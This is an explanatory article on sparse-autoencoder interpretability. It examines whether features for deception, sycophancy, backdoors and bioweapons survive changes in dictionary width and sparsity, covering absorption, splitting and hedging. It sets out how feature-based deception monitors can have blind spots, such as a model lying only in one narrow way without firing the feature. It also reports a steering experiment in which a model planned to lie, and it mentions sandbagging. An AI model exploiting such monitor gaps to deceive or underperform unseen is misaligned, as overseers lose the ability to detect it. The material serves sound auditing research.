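# Do Safety-Relevant Features Survive Changes in the Size and Sparsity of a Sparse Autoencoder?

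## What a sparse autoencoder is and what counts as detecting a concept

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can understand. Each part, called a *feature*, responds to some pattern in the text, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or bugs in computer code. The set of features is called a *dictionary*, and researchers often use that word for the autoencoder itself.

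The method drew attention in AI safety because some features seem to represent things a safety auditor would want to monitor. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained dictionaries on the company's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and making biological weapons. Which features appear depends in part on two numbers chosen by the person training the dictionary. *Width* is the number of features in the dictionary, and *L0* is the average number of features active on a token. An auditor who relies on a deception feature needs to know whether it would still exist and work at a different width or L0.

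### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called the token's *activation*. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Many of the individual numbers respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for meaning in directions in the space instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction, and the length of the activation along that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

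A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. A model can represent more than *n* concepts if their directions overlap a little and few of the concepts occur together, an arrangement called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When only one concept is present, with strength *t*, a reading along its direction gives *t* and a reading along either of the others gives −*t*/2. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers all three values exactly from two dimensions. But when all three concepts are present at equal strength, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no concept is present.

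Both ideas are still hypotheses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, represents the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction captures. If deception were represented the same way, no choice of width or L0 would give it one clean feature. Barez and colleagues also caution that finding one direction that turns refusal up or down does not show that the model represents refusal only there.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

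The autoencoder's job is to undo the packing. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, it turns an activation *x* into a list of feature values *f* and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes one score per feature and uses the function σ to set most of the scores to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, by that feature's value and adds up the results. Each feature therefore has a rule for when it fires and a separate direction that it contributes when it does.

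Training needs no labels. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the activations, and adjust the weights to make this loss small:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The squared term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. *S* is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and gives the feature a short label, such as "sycophantic praise".

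### How width and L0 are set

Width is the number of rows in the encoder, chosen before training starts. Designs differ in how they control L0.

The original design uses a function called ReLU for σ, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its penalty, called L1, is the sum of the feature values. Counting the active features would be more direct, but the count does not change when a weight changes slightly, so gradient-based training cannot use it to adjust the weights. With L1, the trainer chooses λ and finds out the L0 only after training; a larger λ generally gives a sparser dictionary. Because the L1 penalty grows with the size of the feature values as well as the number of active features, it also pushes the values of active features below what an accurate reconstruction needs.

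*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK function, which keeps the *k* largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero, so *k* fixes L0 directly. A deception feature with a fairly high score is still set to zero if *k* other features score higher on that token. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant that applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that simple tokens use fewer features and complicated ones use more.

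Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ. Scores above θ pass through unchanged, and lower scores become zero. They motivate the design with a feature whose score is high when its concept is present and low, but sometimes above zero, when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets those small positive scores through as false alarms. Shifting all the scores down removes the false alarms but also understates the true cases, whereas a threshold removes the false alarms and leaves the true cases unchanged. The penalty is λ times the number of active features. Because that count has no usable gradient, training estimates one from scores close to the threshold. As with L1, the trainer adjusts λ to reach a desired L0. For an auditor, this means that how much evidence counts as the feature firing has already been set during training.

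Dictionaries vary widely in size and sparsity. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. On a sample of ten million tokens, about 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest never fired, which left the largest with roughly 12 million live features. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The public dictionaries that many outside researchers use are much smaller. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) covers dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 features from Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, with target L0s of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150.

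Shi and colleagues warn against reading a sparse autoencoder's width, such as 34 million, as a count of concepts, because the trainer chooses the width and the number of concepts in the model is unknown. Good reconstruction doesn't show that the features correspond to concepts either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own entry, without revealing any structure.

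### Three things "detected" can mean

In the strongest sense, a dictionary detects deception if one feature, labelled "deception", fires when deception is present and stays at zero otherwise. This is *single-feature detection*, and it is what most people picture. Gao and colleagues tested something close to it on 61 labelled classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. For each task, they fitted a one-feature classifier to every feature in turn and kept the best. The classifiers used the scores before TopK had zeroed any, so a feature could do well in this test and still not fire in ordinary use.

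A weaker sense of detecting a concept is *group detection*, in which no single feature is enough but a few together predict the concept. Researchers test for it with a k-sparse probe, a classifier that can use only a small, fixed number of features.

The weakest form is *survival in the reconstruction*, which means that the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$ still carries the information, whichever features put it there. One can test for this by training a linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples) on the rebuilt activations.

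An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model has a direction *d* for deception and an orthogonal direction *a* for talk of the company accounts. In this example, people mention the accounts only to lie about them. Two dictionaries, each with two features, describe the same model.

| Token | Activation | Active in dictionary A | Active in dictionary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | none | none |
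| Ordinary lie | *d* | "deception" | "deception" |
| Lie about the accounts | *d* + *a* | "deception" and "accounts" | "accounting fraud" only |

In dictionary A the two features contribute *d* and *a*. In dictionary B the "accounting fraud" feature contributes *d* + *a* by itself, and the "deception" encoder subtracts any *a* component, so the "deception" feature scores exactly zero on a lie about the accounts. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, but B is sparser, with one active feature where A has two on each token of such a lie. An L1 penalty that weights each feature by the length of its direction, as the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity* does, also falls on those tokens, from 2 to about 1.41, so the loss is lower for B.

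Suppose that, of 1,000 tokens, 60 are ordinary lies and 40 are lies about the accounts. The "deception" feature fires on all 100 lies in A but only 60 in B. A rule that uses both of B's features catches all 100, as does a probe that reads the reconstruction along *d*. B has therefore lost none of the information, even though its "deception" feature alone misses 40 lies. Shi and colleagues give a general version of this construction, which goes back to Chanin and colleagues. They add that it shows which solution the loss rewards but doesn't prove that training always reaches it.

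The "deception" feature also has the same decoder direction, *d*, in both dictionaries, so anyone comparing only directions would conclude that the feature had survived unchanged. Shi and colleagues report a similar result outside this toy example, from experiments by Bal on synthetic data with known directions. Some features matched the correct direction but never activated when the concept was present.

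### Precision and recall

A detector's *precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct. Its *recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases on which it raises an alarm. In dictionary B, the "deception" feature has a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%.

Suppose an auditor has a million transcripts, 100 of which contain sabotage, and a feature fires on 500 transcripts, including 50 of the real cases. Precision is only 10%, but a reviewer can read all 500 and discard the false alarms. Recall is 50%, and the auditor can't learn this from the flagged transcripts, because the other 50 cases are among the 999,500 that nobody will read. Low recall is the more serious problem because it undermines the conclusion auditors most want to draw, that the model did nothing wrong because the feature never fired. If misses were random, a model that misbehaved repeatedly would probably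 trigger the feature eventually. But in dictionary B the misses all fall on one kind of lie, so a model that lied only about the accounts could do so ten thousand times without triggering the "deception" feature.

The usual way of labelling features tests precision but not recall, because it starts with texts on which the feature fired. Templeton and colleagues had another model grade about a thousand activations for each of four features and found that strong activations matched the labels well. They found recall harder to measure and only spot-checked that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages.

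Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity, or how often a feature fires on texts similar to those known to activate it, across many features. They showed a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, asked for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. In one dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had clear, easily predicted meanings. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor generated texts do not explain these failures. Human raters who did not know where the texts came from judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

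Tian and colleagues also varied both dictionary size and L0. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of a million, and at a given width it rose with L0. These averages cover all kinds of features, not safety features specifically; "harmful requests" appears in the paper only as an illustration. The test excluded features that fired too rarely or needed longer context. This removed 79% of the candidates at the largest width, and a feature for rare misconduct could easily be among them. The method also tests a feature only on new texts that resemble its own examples. The "deception" feature of dictionary B would get a perfect score, because its examples are all ordinary lies and the new texts would be too. To find out how well a feature detects deception in general, an auditor has to start from a labelled set of deceptions and count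 how many the feature misses.

### Text about lying and a model that lies

The labelled set could contain text about deception or cases where the model itself deceives someone. Most dictionaries are trained on ordinary text, which includes many examples of people lying to each other. The strongest examples for the "treacherous turns" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet include complaints about internet platforms that bring in advertising once they dominate a market. Those for "biding time" read like film dialogue about revenge. Such features respond to deception as a subject, and may or may not also fire when the model itself deceives someone. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between a model knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

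An experiment in *Scaling Monosemanticity* shows how loosely a feature's label can be connected to the model's behavior. When asked to forget a word, the model claimed that it had, although it cannot do so. One of the features active just before this false answer was labeled as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas, and it usually fires on descriptions of people who feel torn. Setting that feature to twice its normal maximum made the model reveal the word and admit that it could not forget. The experiment used only one prompt and one dictionary, and the feature also fires on many harmless dilemmas, so it would not work as a lie detector as it stands.

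Researchers can also force a feature on, which they call steering, to test whether it affects the model's behaviour. When the team turned the "secrecy" feature up to five times its maximum, the model planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can push the model towards deceit, but the experiment did not measure whether the feature becomes active when the model deceives without steering.

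### What can happen to a concept when the settings change

After someone retrains a dictionary with a different width or L0, a concept that had its own feature may still have one that fires on nearly all the same cases. The concept may instead split into several narrower features, each with low recall for the original concept, so an auditor has to find the whole set. In what researchers call absorption, the old label and direction remain, but some of the cases move to a more specific feature, as in dictionary B. The concept may also merge with another that often accompanies it, such as deception with persuasion. The merged feature can keep its recall, but it loses precision, and the two concepts may no longer be distinguishable in the reconstruction.

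A dictionary may also have no feature for a concept, but other features may still capture the information. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary without a feature for New York City could still identify it by combining a feature for large non-capital cities with one for places in New York state. The information can also be lost altogether. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and no feature in the dictionary can detect a concept that lies entirely in the unexplained remainder, though a linear probe on the original activations might.

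## How width and sparsity make a feature split, fall silent or merge

In the last section's invented example, dictionary B's "deception" feature stayed at zero on every lie about the company accounts. Training can reach a dictionary like B in small steps, because each step slightly lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction perfect.

### Absorption, step by step

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved this for pairs of concepts in which one implies the other. To illustrate their proof with a constructed example, suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u_1$ for deception and $u_2$ for financial deception. Financial deception is always deception, so $u_2$ never occurs without $u_1$. The activation is 0 on an honest passage, $u_1$ on a non-financial deception and $u_1 + u_2$ on a financial one. The dictionary has two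 features, and a number δ between 0 and 1 determines their encoder and decoder directions.

| Feature | Encoder reads | Decoder writes |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | $u_1 - \delta u_2$ | $u_1$ |
| "Financial deception" | $u_2$ | $u_2 + \delta u_1$ |

On an ordinary deception, the first feature has the value 1, the second has the value 0, and the output is $u_1$, as it should be. On a financial deception, the first feature has the value $1 - \delta$ and the second has the value 1, so the output is

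$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2.$$

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. At δ = 0, the dictionary is faithful and uses both features on a financial deception. As δ grows, the second feature supplies more of the deception direction, until at δ = 1 it supplies all of it and the "deception" feature does not activate.

The simplest L1 penalty adds up the feature values, which gives 1 for an ordinary deceptive passage and $2 - \delta$ for a financial one. If 300 of 1,000 deceptive passages are financial, the total is $700 + 300(2 - \delta)$, which falls steadily from 1,300 to 1,000 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. At $\delta = 1$, the "deception" feature fires on only 700 of the 1,000 passages, so its recall is 70%, but its precision is still 100%.

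Shi and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't hold the length of the decoder directions fixed, and the second feature's direction grows as δ does. Weighting each value by the length of its direction, as in the last section's example, corrects for this and weakens the incentive without removing it. The penalty on a financial deception is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls as δ rises to 1, and the total drops from 1,300 to about 1,124.

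Feature absorption also occurs in TopK dictionaries, because representing an example of financial deception with one feature instead of two leaves one of the *k* active features free to reconstruct something else.

Chanin and colleagues also checked whether training ends up at δ = 1. They generated data from four concepts, each with its own direction, and trained a dictionary of four features on it. When the concepts occurred independently, the dictionary recovered all four. They then made the second concept, present in 5% of examples, occur only with the first, present in 25%. The trained dictionary matched the absorbing solution, so the first concept's feature missed the fifth of its cases in which the second concept was also present.

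Absorption was partial when the data were less tidy. When the strength of the general concept varied, the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 on examples that also contained the specific concept, and to zero when the general concept was somewhat weaker than usual. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the activation fell only to 0.67. An auditor who counts a feature as firing only above some threshold could miss many of these cases, even though the feature isn't completely silent.

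### Measuring absorption with spelling

Measuring absorption in a real language model requires a concept whose true cases are all known, so Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries that Google DeepMind had published for it, taking those with about 16,000 and 65,000 features at many L0s. Each prompt gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan" starting with T, and then asked for the first letter of a new word. The researchers recorded the activation on that word and trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters. For each probe, they then found the feature in each dictionary whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

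No dictionary's features did as well as the probes. Features in low-L0 dictionaries tended to be precise but miss many words, while those in high-L0 dictionaries caught more words but raised more false alarms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was on average best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model's layers and 50–100 in the second half. The researchers warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0. If the same holds for safety concepts, an L0 that suits common concepts may be wrong for a rare one.

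One dictionary, with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and reached an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a feature for "short" and its spelling variants did. This second feature's direction overlapped only slightly with the probe for S, about a fifth as much as the first feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

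The researchers set the "short" feature to zero to see whether the model relied on that contribution. The model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average of the other letters, fell by more than 6. Setting any other feature to zero changed the score by less than 0.5. After they removed the part of the "short" feature that pointed along the probe, setting the feature to zero had little effect. So the "short" feature had taken over representing the first letter.

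They then counted such cases across the whole collection. For each letter, they found the main feature or features and collected the words that these all missed but the probe classified correctly. A miss counted as absorption if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other feature. The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

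Shi and colleagues read the average absorption rates as reaching about 0.35. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that features fired less reliably under the same conditions. The researchers found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including L1 and TopK dictionaries they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Changing the width or L0 reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

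The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases where several features share the absorption or where the main feature still fires weakly. It also stops at layer 17, because after that the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the features on the original word has little effect. However, the researchers set the thresholds by hand, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the method wrongly counts something as absorption.

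The experiment used spelling as a stand-in and did not test any safety concept. The word "short" always begins with S, whereas few topics or phrases always involve deception, and the toy experiment suggests that looser links produce weaker absorption. But the researchers could find what their feature missed because the words that begin with S are easy to list, and an auditor has no such list for deception. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the feature with a linear probe for the same concept and looking for inputs where the probe responds strongly, the feature does not, and another active feature points in the probe's direction. The comparison is only as reliable as the labelled examples used to train the probe.

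### Splitting

Unlike absorption, splitting leaves no general feature. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found no single feature for words that begin with L. One feature responded to a capital L and another to a lowercase one, and a classifier that used both did much better than one that used either alone. Such a split does little harm if the auditor finds both features. Splits like this were more common at low L0.

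Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, use a small model to explain why sparsity encourages splitting even when neither concept implies the other. Take two concepts, A and B, each with its own direction. A dictionary can have one feature for each and use both when the concepts occur together. Or it can have three features, for A without B, B without A, and the two together, so that only one is ever active. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of tokens with each concept and $p_{AB}$ the share with both, the average number of active features is

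$$L_0 = p_A + p_B \quad \text{without splitting,} \qquad L_0 = p_A + p_B - p_{AB} \quad \text{with it.}$$

The split dictionary is always sparser, no matter how rarely the two concepts occur together. It needs three features instead of two, and a wider dictionary has room for the extra one.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging dictionaries instead by description length, the number of bits needed to record which features are active and how strongly. Each extra feature adds to the record, so a split is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds. The table applies their formulas to invented numbers, where A is deception, B is talk about money, and each occurs on 10% of tokens.

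| | Unrelated concepts | Closely linked concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with both | 1% | 8% |
| L0 without splitting | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with splitting | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits per token without splitting | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bits per token with splitting | 0.95 | 0.69 |

The split gives a lower L0 in both columns, but a shorter description length only when the concepts are closely linked. But the linked case is more troublesome for an auditor, because the feature for "deception without money" then has a recall of only 20% for deception. The other 80% of deceptions activate the combined feature, whose label might mention only money.

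Very wide dictionaries also score poorly on this measure. For GPT-2, Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate about 1,400 bits per token for an ordinary dictionary of 25,000 features with an L0 of 65, and about 14,000 for one that gives every possible activation its own entry. In their test on images of handwritten digits, the features in the dictionary with the shortest description looked like pen strokes, while those in sparser dictionaries looked like whole digits from the training set.

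When a larger dictionary splits a feature, the split doesn't by itself show that the model distinguishes several meanings, such as several kinds of deception. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which the data consisted of two round clouds of points, so there were only two things to find. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features still achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Some splits do separate real meanings, such as an investment bank and a river bank.

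### Why the best possible dictionaries do this

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that better training would not remove these problems under an L1 penalty, because they are properties of the optimum itself. Dorrell studies an idealised dictionary that has no encoder and can give each feature whatever non-negative value best suits the data. He then asks what must be true of the features when no small change can lower the loss further.

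For two features, the condition is fairly simple. We subtract the average from feature 2's values and rescale them so that the lowest is −1. On the tokens where feature 1 is off, the range of these rescaled values must include −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two features' directions.

Two independent, sparse features satisfy the condition at any angle, because when feature 1 is off, feature 2 is sometimes off and sometimes strongly on, which makes the range wide enough. If feature 1 is "dog" and feature 2 is "labrador", then "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two features point in the same direction and are one feature. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general feature that fires on all its cases and a more specific feature with a different direction. The faithful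 dictionary at δ = 0 fails the condition because its two directions are at right angles.

Splitting solves the problem by giving each breed its own feature, so no two are ever on together. Absorption does the same, but one of its features covers every dog whose breed has no feature of its own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting.

The theory also implies that features can keep splitting as width grows, so no width gives a complete list of them. Suppose two features are active on the same activation. A single feature that points in the activation's direction could replace them with a lower L1 penalty, because the sum of two vectors in different directions is shorter than their lengths added together. With enough spare features, making such replacements everywhere lowers the loss. In the limit, one of the best solutions gives each data point its own feature, although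 points that lie in the same direction from a common centre can share one.

Dorrell tested the condition on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. He checked about 14 million pairs of features, drawn from the 3,700 that were active often enough to test, and found no violations on the kind of web text used for training. He did find violations when he ran the same dictionary on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature for French loan words is rarely active in English, but it fired so widely on French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical feature was. On the training text, the two could occur separately. Similar violations may appear when a dictionary trained on web pages is run on the transcripts an auditor wants to check, such as long logs of an AI agent writing code.

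The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still have poor features. They don't account for the encoder or the effects of designs such as TopK and JumpReLU. Dorrell checked real dictionaries only on pairs and small groups of features.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Extra width can let features split and absorb one another, but a smaller dictionary has a different problem. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when a concept has no feature, features for related concepts take in part of its direction. The reconstruction error, rather than the sparsity penalty, causes this effect, which the paper calls hedging.

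The constructed example shows how this happens when the dictionary has only one feature, which reads and writes along the same direction of length 1. The passages are the same 1,000 deceptive ones, 300 of them financial. If the feature points exactly along $u_1$, it reconstructs the 700 ordinary deceptions perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on each financial one, for a total of 300. If it is tilted about 20 degrees towards $u_2$, the ordinary deceptions contribute an error of about 84 and the financial ones about 105. The total falls to 189, so training favours the mixture. In a similar toy experiment, where the specific concept appeared with the general one a fifth of the time, Chanin and colleagues found that the trained feature contained about a quarter as much of the second direction as of the first.

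The leaning feature still fires on all 1,000 deceptions and on nothing else, because in this example $u_2$ never occurs without $u_1$. Hedging harms detection more when each concept can occur without the other, as with deception and persuasion, because honest persuasion can then activate the deception feature. In the toy experiments, a strong sparsity penalty could prevent this kind of mixing, since the mixed feature fires more often than a pure one. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other, and a stronger penalty doesn't help. The feature then scores lower on the unusual cases where both concepts are present, and may miss them.

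Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in real dictionaries by adding 64 new features to a trained dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and continuing training. They trained a copy without the new features for the same time. If the old features had included parts of the concepts that the new ones now represent, losing those parts should shift their decoder directions along the new directions. Absorption would not produce this shift, because it changes the general feature's encoder but not its decoder. In one test, they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used when linking to style sheets.

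They repeated the measurement at widths from 128 to about 65,000. Hedging fell as width increased but never reached zero, and it was far more severe at 4,096 features and below. L0 had much less effect, although very sparse BatchTopK dictionaries hedged somewhat more. The measurement covers features of every kind and does not show how much hedging weakens any one of them as a detector. The widest of these dictionaries is far smaller than those Templeton and colleagues trained.

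Shi and colleagues add that a merged feature can be accurate, since the model itself may represent two correlated concepts together. If a model represents flattery and agreement as one concept, a dictionary that separates them describes the model less accurately, even if an auditor would find the separation convenient.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to have the width without the absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features in which the first 2,048 also had to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

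$$L = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features. A small extra term, left out here, keeps features from dying.

In the constructed example, suppose "deception" is in the first group and "financial deception" appears only in a later one. Without absorption, the first group reconstructs $u_1$ on a passage with financial deception and misses only $u_2$, so its squared error is 1. With full absorption, the first group has no active features on that passage, and its squared error is 2. The later feature can't reduce this error because the first reconstruction doesn't include it. Absorption still uses one fewer active feature, but it now increases the error of the first reconstruction.

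On the first-letter task, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary trained on the same data. It needed an average of one feature per letter, compared with three for the ordinary dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues also followed a concept across widths in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features had both a specific "Lily" feature and a general feature for female words that still fired on "Lily".

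Across nested dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, most scores on SAEBench, a standard evaluation suite, improved or held steady as width increased, while scores for other designs often got worse. The tests covered concepts such as professions, sentiment and programming languages, which are also stand-ins for safety concepts.

Nesting has modest direct drawbacks. The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. A less obvious drawback is that the first groups are themselves narrow dictionaries, so they are subject to hedging. Chanin and colleagues conclude that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging. In the example, the first group's "deception" feature would keep firing on financial deceptions, but its direction would shift towards $u_2$.

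Chanin and colleagues suggest balancing absorption against hedging. Absorption puts a negative amount of the specific concept into the general feature's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the right mixture could cancel out. They gave each group's error its own weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group recovered all four almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each group about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This beat both the ordinary design and the standard nested one on several tests. A higher weight did better on one test of removing unwanted correlations, and they could not explain why. They also show that no single weight can always balance every pair of concepts.

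Nesting is also likely to help common concepts more than rare ones. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct ordinary text, so they will mostly represent things that appear often. A feature for sabotage might end up in the last group, where the nested loss does not stop another feature in the same group from absorbing some of its cases. The nested loss also does not guarantee that a feature will reappear in another dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the early features are general and useful, but that a second training run or a different L0 may produce different ones.

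## Choosing a width: which safety concepts get a feature of their own

A wider dictionary can represent rarer concepts, but it also allows more splitting and absorption. An auditor choosing a width needs to know whether a particular safety concept is likely to get its own feature, be split across several, or be partly absorbed into others. The original comparison used the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, which have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. All three were trained on activations from the same middle layer with the same L1 penalty, so width was the main deliberate difference between them.

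### What the larger dictionaries added

Templeton and colleagues looked across the three dictionaries for features with similar directions. The smallest dictionary's single San Francisco feature split into two in the middle dictionary and eleven in the largest. The extra width also added a topic. The two larger dictionaries had a group of features about earthquakes, and none of the nearest features in the smallest dictionary seemed related to them.

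With 34 million features, the researchers still found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A borough that failed this test may still have been identifiable from several broader features together. For boroughs that passed, the test showed that a feature had the right label but didn't measure how many mentions of the borough that feature would miss.

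### The frequency rule

Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues tested this with chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, using 100 to 200 concepts of each kind. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the dictionaries' training data, then checked which dictionaries had a feature for it. Common elements almost always had one and rare elements did not. Larger dictionaries covered rarer concepts, and each dictionary's frequency cut-off was roughly the same for all four categories.

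The rule they found uses the number of alive features, *N*, and the concept's frequency per token, *f*. A dictionary has an even chance of containing a feature for the concept when *f* is slightly below 1/*N*. After the researchers rescaled the results by *N*, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, so the chance depends mainly on the product of the two numbers:

$$P(\text{own feature}) \approx S(\log fN)$$

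*S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and reaches one half where *fN* is a little below 1. For a concept that appears once in 5 million tokens, the rule gives the following.

| Dictionary | Dead features | Alive features (*N*) | *fN* | Chance of its own feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 0.2 | low |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 0.5 | somewhat below even |
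| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 2.4 | above even |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, because many of the added features are dead. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary had about 15 million alive features, more than the Claude dictionary twice its size. An auditor comparing dictionaries should therefore ask for the number of alive features as well as the stated width.

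Under this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the dictionary needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, ten times as many features require ten times as much text. Training computation is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise about a hundredfold. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had, unless someone found more efficient methods.

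Among safety concepts, this rule probably applies best to dangerous knowledge, because pathogens and nerve agents have names that one can search for. Even names can mislead a search. The researchers deliberately chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, and their search still counted the verb "lead" as the metal. Deception is harder to count because people lie, bluff, stall and leave things out, mostly without using the word "deception", so an auditor can't easily estimate *f*. Deception in general is surely common enough to have a feature in any of these dictionaries, but a narrow form of it, such as a model deliberately failing a test of its abilities, might be too rare to have one in any of the three.

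Which concepts get a feature also depends on the training text, which contained none of the conversations between a human and an assistant on which Anthropic fine-tunes Claude. Features for dialogue and chatbots did fire on such conversations, but the dictionaries had learned them from interviews, film scripts and online discussions. Something that Claude does only when acting as an assistant would almost never have appeared in that text, so under the rule it would be unlikely to get its own feature at any practical width.

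### Which safety features came from which dictionary

The safety features that Templeton and colleagues identify individually all come from the smallest or the largest dictionary. The table lists some of them, with the paper's descriptions shortened.

| Topic | 1 million features | 34 million features |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | unsafe code; code errors | backdoors |
| Flattery | sycophantic praise | sarcastic praise |
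| Deceit and scheming | secrecy; betrayal; seeming harmless but being dangerous | treacherous turns; biding time; manipulation; people fooling others |
| Biological weapons | discussion of biological weapons or warfare | developing biological weapons; making viruses more transmissible; accidental or deliberate release |

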